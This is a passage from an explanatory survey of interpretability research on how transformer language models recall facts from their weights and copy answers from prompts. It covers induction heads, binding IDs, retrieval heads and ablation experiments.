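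Geva and colleagues then examined what the subject's position contains by the time information moves from it to the last position. They decoded the top 50 tokens there and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the tokens include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", none of which appears in the prompt. The researchers call this process subject enrichment. If the same happens for Poland, its position comes to hold Warsaw, the złoty and the Polish language before the model has selected the capital.

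Early feed-forward layers add most of the information related to the subject. When Geva and colleagues set ten consecutive feed-forward outputs to zero at the subject's last token, the share of related words among the top tokens fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This measure can overcount recalled facts, since a word can appear in an article without being a fact about its subject. For example, the top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

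Finally, the model has to select one attribute. Geva and colleagues decoded each layer's attention output at the last position. For 68.2% of the queries, the top token in at least one layer was already the final answer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. At the moment of extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th among the tokens decoded from the subject's position, so the attention heads were not simply copying the top-ranked token. Extraction also depends on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when the heads received the subject's representation from an early layer.

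Some attention heads store facts in their weights. In 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head map a token of the subject directly to the answer. Geva and colleagues found these mappings in 150 of GPT-2 XL's heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. The percentages are approximate because they count a mapping if the answer is among the top ten tokens. They also use the subject's raw token vectors instead of the enriched ones that the head normally reads.

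### Where the two accounts meet

In both accounts, attention must carry information from the subject to the last position, and feed-forward layers are essential to recall. The accounts differ on what information the attention heads carry.

| | Merullo and colleagues | Geva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attention brings to the last position | The subject, "Poland" | The answer, "Warsaw" |
| Facts about the subject come from | Not examined | Early feed-forward layers, at the subject's position |
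| The answer first appears through | A late feed-forward layer, at the last position | Attention heads that read the enriched subject |

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of relations. Merullo and colleagues see argument formation only when each subject has its own answer, while Geva and colleagues include relations such as ownership, where many companies can have the same owner. GPT-2 Medium still answers well on the nationality and language tasks, where the argument never appears. An attention head that extracts the answer directly would explain this.

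The way Geva and colleagues count extractions also favours attention, because they credit a feed-forward layer only if its output alone decodes to the answer. A vector that promotes Warsaw when the stream holds Poland and Beijing when it holds China can't decode to both cities by itself, so their method would miss the kind of update that Merullo and colleagues describe. The 31.3% figure therefore likely understates what feed-forward layers do at the last position.

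Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model could use either mechanism, depending on whether it has enriched the subject. If it hasn't, the heads can only copy the plain word "Poland", and a later layer has to convert it. This is speculation, but a closer study of individual components found both kinds of processing in one model.

*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examines GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 15 countries in 15 differently worded prompts. The country becomes visible at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. Head 8 in layer 9 and head 0 in layer 10 contribute most. Both attend mainly to the country, and the more they attend to it, the more strongly their output points towards the country's name, as argument formation requires.

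However, head 8 also converts countries into capitals. When Lv and colleagues applied its weights to the representation of a country, the right capital appeared among the five most likely tokens. The head passes on both the argument and some of the answer, so it partly fits each account. It is inactive when the model is asked who developed a product, whereas head 0 in layer 10 takes part in both tasks.

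The rest of the conversion happens in feed-forward layer 10. Decoded alone, its output gives almost no probability to either the country or the capital. To find out how it nevertheless changes the ranking, Lv and colleagues approximated the output $m$ as

$$m \approx c + \sum_j w_j a_j + w_r r$$

where $a_j$ are the outputs of the layer's heads, $r$ is the stream before the layer, and the weights $w$ and the vector $c$ are the same for every prompt. In the plane that contains the directions for the country and the capital, $c$ points almost exactly from the country towards the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946 (1 would be a perfect match). A vector that stays fixed across countries and pushes from country to capital is what Merullo and colleagues found by moving $o_{\text{city}}$ between prompts. The match is looser in other cases, at 0.661 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.821 in GPT-2 Large,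 and high values arise by chance more easily in a plane than in a model's full space.

### Recall with and without examples

Merullo and colleagues used a worked example in most of their prompts, while the queries in the other accounts usually have none, so the accounts might not be comparable if examples change how recall works. Lv and colleagues tested prompts with zero, one and two examples and found mostly the same influential heads each time. The country also rises before the capital in all three settings. A model apparently recalls a capital in much the same way whether or not the prompt includes another capital as an example.

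Examples make the process start earlier and make the model more likely to give an answer. The country and its capital become visible at layer 8 instead of layer 9, as an additional head starts moving the country's name. Another head in layer 8 attends to the capitals in the examples, which may indicate that the answer should be a city name. Without examples, GPT-2 Small often gives a safe continuation such as "not" a higher probability. Wording has a similar effect. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of Poland is" to "Poland's capital is" (using their own set of countries), the country's probability at layer 9 dropped from about 50% to 5%, and "located" became the most likely word. Adding one example removed this difference.

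Lv and colleagues also revise the third stage, saturation. They found that the probabilities of both country and capital fall in the last layers, with or without examples. Merullo and colleagues had tracked ranks instead, and a word can stay in first place while its probability falls. In GPT-2 Small, many heads in the final layer add common tokens such as "the" and "and", and the last feed-forward layer pushes the prediction towards an average over the training text. Without examples in the prompt, removing both influences raised the capital's probability to about 26%. Lv and colleagues interpret the final layer as a safeguard against confident mistakes, which training penalises heavily, though this explanation is harder to test than the drop in probability itself.

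### Tests in newer models

The three-stage trace and the enrichment account both came from studies of GPT models released between 2019 and 2021, although Merullo and colleagues also followed the trace in the larger BLOOM. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) repeats the causal tracing experiments on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. In all of these families, early layers at the subject's last token contribute to recall. Restoring activations one at a time had the largest effect in early feed-forward layers for most GPT and Llama models. In Qwen, restoring activations in early attention layers also had a large effect.

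A follow-up experiment gave a different result for Qwen. It restores the subject's representation but keeps one component at its corrupted value, to see how much of the recovered probability depends on that component. The authors applied it to the attention layer and the feed-forward layer where the effects were most concentrated:

| Share of recovery lost | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B |
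|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feed-forward layer | 70% | 89% | 84% | 84% |
| Without the attention layer | 31% | 11% | 8% | 0% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on feed-forward layers as much as Llama does. The authors argue that the test underestimates attention, because information can reach its destination through other heads. They give more weight to the experiment with blocked layers, which suggested that facts are stored in attention. But early attention also has to combine the tokens of a long name before a feed-forward layer can look up a fact, and that explanation fits the numbers in the table at least as well.

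The results don't consistently follow model family either. Blocking early attention removed more related words in Llama 3.2 3B, as it did in most Qwen models, but gave inconsistent results in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen. The study used 100 facts per model and prompts without examples, and it focused on the subject's position. It therefore tests subject enrichment, not whether newer models bring "Poland" to the last position and add a common vector to reach "Warsaw".

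## How an answer is copied from the prompt

To copy "Warsaw", a model has to find the word in the prompt and move it to the last position. Moving it is simple, because an attention head that passes tokens through unchanged will do it. Finding it is harder, because the head has to attend to "Warsaw" and not to the other words. Researchers understand this step best for text that repeats exactly.

### The induction circuit

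*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the token sequence A B C A B as an example. If the pattern continues, the next token is C. But C's position starts out with a representation of C alone, and nothing there shows that B came before it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* describes how two attention heads in different layers solve this problem:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a record of the token there. C's position now contains both "C" and "preceded by B".
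2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, which is the second B. The query matches the key at C's position, because that key contains the record "preceded by B".
3. The induction head reads C from that position, and its output raises the logit of C.

The record of B affects only where the head attends, not what it copies.

The circuit needs two layers of attention because the token to be copied and the current token share no information at the start, according to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). It needs no other layers. The study trained a model with only two attention layers, each with one head, to match items with their labels, and left out feed-forward layers because the task didn't require them.

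To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers show it a sequence of random tokens and then repeat the sequence. The weights contain nothing that would help to predict random tokens, so the model can predict the repeat only by copying. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and its repeat $x'_1, \dots, x'_L$, the prefix-matching score of a head is

$$\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} A[x'_i, x_{i+1}]$$

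where $A[x'_i, x_{i+1}]$ is the attention weight from a repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. (For the last token, $x_{L+1}$ is the start of the repeat.) Suppose the sequence is "mug fox lamp mug fox lamp", and compare an induction head with a head that spreads its attention evenly over everything so far:

| Repeated token | Token that followed it before | Induction head | Even attention |
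|---|---|---|---|
| mug | fox | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| fox | lamp | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| lamp | mug | 0.7 | 0.17 |
| Score | | 0.8 | 0.21 |

A head that spreads its attention evenly scores as high as 0.21 only because the sequence is so short. With 25 tokens shown twice, it would score less than 0.03. A head that attends to the earlier "mug" instead of the "fox" after it also scores close to zero. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) measures that pattern separately and calls it anti-induction, because the pattern helps to predict the preceding token.

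The prefix-matching score measures where a head attends but not what it outputs, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* adds a copying score, which compares how much the head raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises other tokens' logits. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) applied both tests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and only 7 of the model's 1,024 heads passed both. Some researchers use prefix matching alone. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) defends this choice, arguing that nearly all heads contribute something to copying, so a copying score doesn't clearly pick out induction heads.

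The number of induction heads does not reliably predict how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction head if its prefix-matching score is above 0.3, and finds 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models of the same size with an added component for copying have only 4, yet they copy random sequences better.

### When an exact match is not enough

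In the prompt "The capital of Somalia is Mogadishu. The capital of Poland is Warsaw. The capital of Poland is", the current token is the final "is". The same token appears twice earlier, followed once by "Mogadishu" and once by "Warsaw". An induction head that matches only the current token would attend equally to both cities.

*A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies how models choose between several earlier continuations of the same token. The test sequences consist of a few fixed chunks, such as "a b c", "b c a" and "c b a", in random order. After "c", the next token is "a" in one chunk and "b" in another, so the model has to identify which chunk it is in. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to do this within the prompt.

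Induction heads in early layers attended to all the earlier continuations, including those from the wrong kind of chunk. Some induction heads in later layers came to attend more to continuations from the right kind as the prompt went on. The same difference appeared in ordinary English. One prompt mentioned San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then returned to the Alamo and stopped after "San". A late head attended more to "Antonio", while an early head attended about equally to "Antonio" and "Francisco".

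When Saanum and colleagues set the output of all induction heads to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance on the artificial sequences, and the largest did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. They also removed a single head that attends one token back. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one, but it almost completely lost its preference for the right context. The removed head must therefore have passed on more than the identity of one token. This is possible because the vector it reads already contains information about earlier parts of the text.

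Matching a longer stretch of context is enough to choose "Warsaw" after "The capital of Poland is". It doesn't help much if the question is "Which city is the seat of the Polish government?", because the words in the question don't match the words before "Warsaw" earlier in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* suggests that induction heads also complete approximate patterns, where the current text only resembles the earlier text. Its evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is mainly correlational.

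### Token and concept induction heads

A model may read "waxwing", a bird, as three tokens, "w", "ax" and "wing". In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that some heads, which they call token induction heads, copy one token at a time, while others, which they call concept induction heads, copy the meaning of a whole word.

They identified both types with activation patching. To measure token copying, they ran the model on a repeated sequence of random tokens and recorded each head's output just before a token $r_1$ was due to repeat. They then ran it on a corrupted prompt with a different first half, so that the model had nothing to copy, and inserted the recorded output of one head. The token copying score is the average rise in the probability of $r_1$:

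$$\text{token copying} = \operatorname{mean}_r\big[P(r_1 \mid \text{patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

For concept copying, the first half of the prompt ends with a word such as "waxwing" and the second half ends with its first token, "w". The researchers inserted the head's output at the position before "w", but measured its effect one position later, where the model should predict the second token, "ax":

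$$\text{concept copying} = \operatorname{mean}_c\big[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\big]$$

A head that copies one token at a time would supply "w", which the prompt already contains. If the patch also makes "ax" more likely, the head probably carries information about the whole word.

A head could also pass this test by copying several tokens at once without representing their meaning. Feucht and colleagues checked for this by repeating the delayed measurement with random tokens. In each of the four models they studied, the largest effect was at most a third as large as with real words and names. But the effects of single heads are small even for real words. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raises the probability of the second token by about 0.001 on average, and the next strongest by about a tenth of that. The scores are useful for ranking heads, but removing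 many of them together gives better evidence of what they do.

Token heads and concept heads attend to different parts of a word. If the next word to copy is "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attend to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". By the last piece, the model has read the whole word and can represent its meaning there. This fits the finding by Geva, Bastings and colleagues that facts about a subject collect at its last token. A few heads attend to both parts.

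For the ablation tests, Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words followed by a second list with the last word missing. The second list repeated the first, translated it into English, or gave synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama-2-7b were:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little change |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
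| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops |

The model can copy English words with either set of heads, but the output depends on which set it uses. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence that it would otherwise have copied exactly. It reordered the phrases and omitted some words, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b did the same with computer code, turning a loop into a more compact expression for the same computation.

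Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results in the list tasks, though removing concept heads from OLMo also reduced its ability to copy random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also worsened performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two types of head may not have fully separated in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens compared with at least 2 trillion for the other models. The separation is also weaker for single-token words, as expected if one type copies tokens and the other copies words.

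*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) provides supporting evidence from novels. It follows 16 heads that attend to distant earlier occurrences of the current token, and predicts that whatever came next there will come next again. When these heads chose better than a competing method, the earlier occurrence and the current one usually didn't share even one preceding token, so the heads must have been using something other than a literal match.

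### Copying a meaning

Translation in these lists is an abstractive task by Merullo and colleagues' definition. For example, one French list ends with "saumons", and the English word for it is not in the prompt. But translation still depends on concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of "saumons" from the first list to the last position.

The information these heads carry doesn't seem specific to any one language. Feucht and colleagues recorded the outputs of 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b on a prompt that asks for the Italian translation of the Spanish word for "child". They then inserted these outputs while the model processed a prompt that asks it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". The inserted outputs changed the meaning of the answer but not its language, which depends more on function-vector heads.

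To translate, the model therefore copies a meaning from the prompt and recalls the English word for it from its weights. This resembles the three-stage account of naming a capital, in which attention first brings "Poland" to the last position and later layers convert it into "Warsaw". In both abstractive tasks, the model first moves content from the prompt, as it does in an extractive task, and then converts it.

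An extractive task can also depend on stored knowledge, so the two kinds of task overlap. If a model copies an English word through its concept heads, the heads supply the meaning, and the model still has to turn that meaning into the right tokens. The paraphrases suggest that it doesn't always reproduce the original wording.

### Linking a name to its attribute

A prompt often contains several facts of the same kind, and the model has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studies this with prompts stating that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to retrieve "Thailand" from the prompt, because nothing in its weights connects this Bob with Thailand, and then recall the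 capital, which the prompt doesn't name.

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair a marker, which they call a binding ID. The marker is a vector that the model adds to the representations of both the person and the country. If $e$ is a person, $a$ a country and $k$ the number of the pair, the two representations are

$$f_E(e) + b_E(k) \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

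where $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the words themselves and $b_E$ and $b_A$ are the markers. Alice and France have the markers for pair 0, and Bob and Thailand those for pair 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model retrieves the country whose marker matches his.

If this is right, swapping the markers should make the model answer as if Alice lived in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. To find the difference between the country markers, the researchers subtracted the average representation of the first country from that of the second, over many prompts. The countries themselves average out, which leaves $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. They then added this vector to the representation of France and subtracted it from that of Thailand. They did the same for the people. For a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the accuracy by the original pairs was:

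| Markers swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of markers reversed the answers, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the markers' direction, not just on disturbing the model.

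The markers also work across tasks. When Feng and Steinhardt removed them from prompts with three people and three countries, accuracy fell to about chance (0.33). Substituting markers from a task about fruits raised it to 0.80, and markers from a task about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, compared with 0.88 for markers from the original task. Markers from a task with longer biographical attributes raised it to only 0.47. Larger models used the markers more reliably. However, Feng and Steinhardt found that the model uses a different mechanism in one question-answering task.

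Separately, they changed the position information that the model attaches to each token, so that the representations of the two people moved past each other. The answers hardly changed, so the model doesn't find the right country by its distance from the name. The markers could still encode the order in which the pairs appeared, since a marker for "second pair" would move with the representation.

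### Order, names and pointers

Later work concluded that models do use this order, finding an answer by the position of its pair in the list. Most of the tests used short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of up to 20 groups of linked words and found that models combine order with two other kinds of information.

One of their prompts lists that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. Another lists that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The researchers took the residual stream at the last position of the prompt about Ann, before the model had retrieved an answer, and inserted it into the prompt about Tim. The new answer depends on which information the vector contains:

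| Mechanism | Information from the prompt about Ann | Answer in the prompt about Tim |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | jam |
| Lexical | The name "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to the word "pie" | pie |

The lexical mechanism is the most intuitive, but it doesn't work for "Who loves tea?". Attention only reads earlier positions, so the model can't attach "tea" to the position of "Tim", which comes before it, and a head that searches for "tea" won't find it there. The reflexive mechanism instead uses "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim", which a later step follows to the name.

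A pointer to "pie" is hard to tell apart from the answer "pie" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them by changing the prompt about Ann so that the answer was "cod", which doesn't appear in the prompt about Tim. When they inserted the vector from the usual layer, the model didn't answer "cod", because the pointer had nothing to point to. When they inserted the vector from one layer later, after retrieval, the model answered "cod". The last position therefore contains a pointer to the word at the earlier layer, but not yet the word itself.

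Models rely almost entirely on order for the first and last groups of a long list. In the middle of 20 groups, order alone explained only about 20% of the answers of Gemma 2 2B, the model studied most closely. Many of its other answers came from nearby groups, which suggests that the model had only a vague record of the position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this. The model uses mainly the reflexive mechanism when asked for the first word of a group, and mainly the lexical one when asked for the last.

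Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarise this in a formula for the score $Y_i$ of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve, so it also gives some support to neighbouring groups, and it is wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each support a single group, with a weight that depends on that group's position in the list.

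The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma's answers, then compared its predictions with the model's own probabilities on a scale where 1 means identical. The formula scored 0.95 on average. A formula that uses only the exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50). The probabilities were averaged over many prompts, so a score of 0.95 doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine models tested, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters.

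The mixture changes when other text separates the groups. With about 10,000 tokens of filler, Gemma's lexical mechanism weakened, and its record of position nearly disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts.

### Retrieval heads in long prompts

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that copy an answer out of a long document. They used a "needle in a haystack" test, hiding a sentence (the needle) in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asking the models about the needle. They chose needles the models couldn't have known from training. One was that the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

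As the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if the position it attends to most is in the needle and holds the same token that the model is producing. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies in this way:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

where $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set that head $h$ copies. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1.

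Only about 3% to 6% of heads in each model passed this threshold. The models used largely the same heads after further training for longer prompts or chat. Some retrieval heads, including 12 in a version of Llama 2 7B, copied part of the needle in every test, while weaker ones were active only for certain words or contexts.

When the researchers disabled the 50 strongest retrieval heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling random heads did much less damage. With only the strongest heads disabled, models tended to retrieve part of the needle, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. With more heads disabled, they invented a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.

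Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct on questions about recent news articles that it couldn't have seen in training. Disabling retrieval heads lowered its F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two conditions they report. Disabling them had little effect on three other benchmarks when the model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model answering from memory. That explanation is more plausible for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems whose numbers are in the prompt. When the model wrote out its reasoning, its performance fell substantially because it could no longer reliably refer back to the question.

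The retrieval score only counts literal copying. If a document says "Warsaw" and the answer has to be in French, a head's score doesn't rise when it retrieves the city's meaning and produces "Varsovie". *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead selects heads by how much they attend from the question to the relevant part of the document. Using these heads to choose which passages the model should read improved results by over 10% on two tests that require combining several pieces of information. *DySCO* (2026), a method for improving how models handle long prompts, uses the same criterion because it works across many subjects and tasks. These gains show that the heads find useful passages, but not that the model normally depends on these heads for its answers.

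A fixed list of retrieval heads may also be too simple. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, report that the set of active retrieval heads changes from one generated token to the next, and that heads chosen for their average behaviour can't effectively replace the ones active at a particular step. They also found that the model's internal state helps predict which heads will be active later. An experiment that removes the same heads throughout an answer could therefore miss some heads the model needs for a particular word.

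## Which parts can be removed without losing each kind of answer

If recall and copying use separate parts, removing some parts should stop a model from recalling "Warsaw" but not from copying it, and removing others should do the opposite. Merullo and colleagues removed feed-forward layers to test for loss of recall. Kahardipraja and colleagues removed attention heads to test for loss of recall and loss of copying.

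### Removing feed-forward layers from the top down

Merullo and colleagues used 200 of the questions about coloured objects, each with one worked example. The extractive and abstractive versions of a prompt differ by one capital letter, which changes the correct reply from "brown", as written in the prompt, to "Brown".

The researchers removed feed-forward layers from the top of the model down, keeping all the attention layers, and measured accuracy after each cut. In GPT-2 Medium, for instance, they removed the last 5 of the 24 feed-forward layers, then the last 10, and so on. In all six models they tested, accuracy on the abstractive version collapsed well before accuracy on the extractive version. They found the same pattern with capital cities.

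The clearest numbers come from BLOOM, the largest of the six models. Removing 24 feed-forward layers deleted 39 billion of its 176 billion parameters. Extractive accuracy fell by 17% and abstractive accuracy by 73%, to 1%.

Merullo and colleagues don't specify whether these losses are in percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, but the 73% is almost certainly in points. BLOOM ended at 1%, so it started at 74% if it lost 73 points, but at only 3.7% if it lost 73% of its original accuracy. The lower figure is hard to believe because the much smaller GPT-2 Medium scores 41% on the same task. The 17% is in the same sentence, so it is presumably also in points. If it is relative instead, the difference is small, since losing 17% of a starting accuracy of 80%, for example, would be a loss of about 14 points.

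### When each answer appears

The layer-by-layer trace of GPT-2 Medium helps explain the result. When the model has to recall the capital, it goes through a "Poland" stage before "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 19. When the prompt states the capital, "Warsaw" becomes the top token at layer 16, without the "Poland" stage. Averaged over many countries, the curves for country and capital also cross in an X when the model has to recall the capital, but not when the prompt states it.

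The first cut in GPT-2 Medium removes feed-forward layers 19 to 23 (numbered as in the trace), including the one that turns "Poland" into "Warsaw" in the abstractive prompt. In the extractive prompt, "Warsaw" has already been the top token for three layers by then, so it only has to remain the top token.

However, the result may depend on the position of the removed layers rather than their type. Cutting from the top removes late layers first, so it spares any answer that forms early, whichever components formed it. Since the trace samples the residual stream only once per layer, it doesn't show which component makes "Warsaw" the top prediction at layer 16. Removing feed-forward layers from the bottom up, or removing late attention layers as well, would help separate the effect of a component's type from that of its position.

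Merullo and colleagues claim in their introduction that feed-forward layers "can be ablated entirely" with little harm to extractive tasks. Their discussion of the experiment supports the narrower claim that a model can copy without many of its middle and late feed-forward layers. The early ones may still matter, for example by combining the pieces of a long name into a representation that attention heads can match.

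### Difficulty, capital letters and general damage

The extractive version of the capitals task is much easier, so its accuracy could fall less even if removing layers damaged both versions equally. Suppose "Warsaw" leads the next most likely token by 6 logits when the prompt states it, and by 2 when the model has to recall it. If removing some layers reduces both leads by 3, the model still copies "Warsaw" but no longer recalls it. Accuracy then falls only on the abstractive task, although the removed layers contributed equally to both.

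The coloured objects reduce this problem because the two prompts are almost identical, but they don't remove it, since a model that answers "Brown" has to follow the example's capitalisation as well as find the right colour. The extractive version also allows more lucky guesses. One of the prompts lists five objects in five colours, so a damaged model that picks one of the listed colours at random is right a fifth of the time. If it has also lost the ability to capitalise, its guesses are always wrong in the abstractive version.

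The more serious limitation is that capitalising a word doesn't require recalling a fact about the world. Merullo and colleagues chose this task to study only whether the model gives its answer in the right format. In both versions, the model has to find the sheet of paper in the list and retrieve its colour, and the abstractive version also requires it to change "brown" to "Brown". The result is good evidence that late feed-forward layers make this change, but it fits a shared process with an extra step at least as well as it fits two separate mechanisms. The capital-cities task involves a fact, but its two versions differ in difficulty.

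Removing feed-forward layers could also cause damage unrelated to capitals or colours, because attention heads in later layers normally read a residual stream that includes the feed-forward outputs and may work badly without them. An experiment on GPT-2 Medium provides some evidence that this isn't the main cause. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the top third of the feed-forward layers with the fixed capitalisation vector, accuracy recovered to 72% of the intact model's score. The vector doesn't encode which colour is correct, so the damaged model must still have found the right one in many of the failed cases. When they subtracted the vector instead, accuracy on the abstractive version fell to 0%.

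On the extractive version, adding the vector hurt performance, as expected if it pushes the model from "brown" to "Brown". Subtracting it should push the model towards the correct lower-case answer, but this also hurt performance, though less. The vector must therefore do something besides changing the case of a letter. Merullo and colleagues suggest that any feed-forward intervention may be harmful when the task doesn't need those layers, but they didn't test this.

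None of these experiments removes attention heads, so they can't show whether the opposite loss is possible.

### Finding the heads for each setting

Kahardipraja and colleagues looked for attention heads whose removal affects one kind of answer more than the other. They studied three models tuned to follow instructions: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 1,024 heads each, and Gemma-2-9B-it, with 672.

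The researchers first used layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each head contributes to an answer. The method starts with the answer's logit and works backwards, dividing the logit among the components that produced it. If a logit of 3 is the sum of 2 from one head and 1 from another, the heads receive relevance of 2 and 1. The method then divides each head's relevance among its inputs, and continues back to the prompt. A head in an early layer can therefore get credit for information that a later layer uses. The researchers kept only positive relevance, so a head that suppresses the answer gets no credit.

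The relevance of head $h$ to an answer $y$ is

$$R_h(y) = \sum_i \sum_k \max\big(R(z^h_{i,k} \mid y),\, 0\big)$$

where $z^h_{i,k}$ is the $k$th number in the head's output at position $i$. The researchers averaged this over many questions in two settings and took the difference:

$$D_h = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{open}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{false}})\big] - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{closed}}\big[R_h(y_{\text{true}})\big]$$

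In the open-book setting, the model gets a passage that states a false answer $y_{\text{false}}$. For example, one passage says that the singer Carrie Underwood, rather than Louis XIV, was the monarch who expanded the palace of Versailles. A model that names Underwood must have taken the answer from the passage, because the claim is very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. In the closed-book setting, the model gets no passage, and the researchers used only questions that it answered correctly.

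The 100 heads with the highest difference are the in-context heads, and the 100 with the lowest are the parametric heads. Each set contains between 10% and 15% of a model's heads. Some invented values show how the score sorts them:

| Head | Open-book relevance | Closed-book relevance | Difference | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | In-context |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | Parametric |
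| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | Neither |

Head C matters as much as head A for copying and more than head B for recall, but it belongs to neither set. The score is designed to find differences, so it can't show how many heads both kinds of answer depend on. In Llama, 824 heads are in neither set.

### What the model loses without them

Kahardipraja and colleagues then set the chosen heads to zero and measured how much of the correct answer appeared in the model's reply, a score called recall (not to be confused with recall from memory). They removed in-context heads when the model had a passage and parametric heads when it didn't. In Llama, removing 20 heads lowered the score by between 13.86% and 63.84%, depending on the dataset and setting. Removing 100 lowered it by between 44.26% and 68.66%. Removing random heads had almost no effect.

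It isn't clear whether these figures are percentage points. Before ablation, Llama's scores ranged from about 52 without a passage to 88 with a correct one, so either reading is possible. The ranges also combine the open-book and closed-book settings, so they don't show in which setting scores fell more.

The researchers selected the heads using NQ-Swap, a dataset based on real Google searches. Removing these heads also worsened answers to trivia questions from a second dataset, TriviaQA, so they aren't specific to the questions used to select them.

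Llama failed in different ways depending on which heads the researchers removed. Without its parametric heads, it dated the song "Theme from A Summer Place" to 1967 instead of 1959. When asked who plays Timon in *The Lion King* on Broadway, it replied that it had no information. Without its in-context heads, it ignored the false passage about Versailles and named Louis XIV, the true answer. Without either set, it could no longer read a simple number from a passage. When asked how many episodes a television season had, it listed the years in which the season aired.

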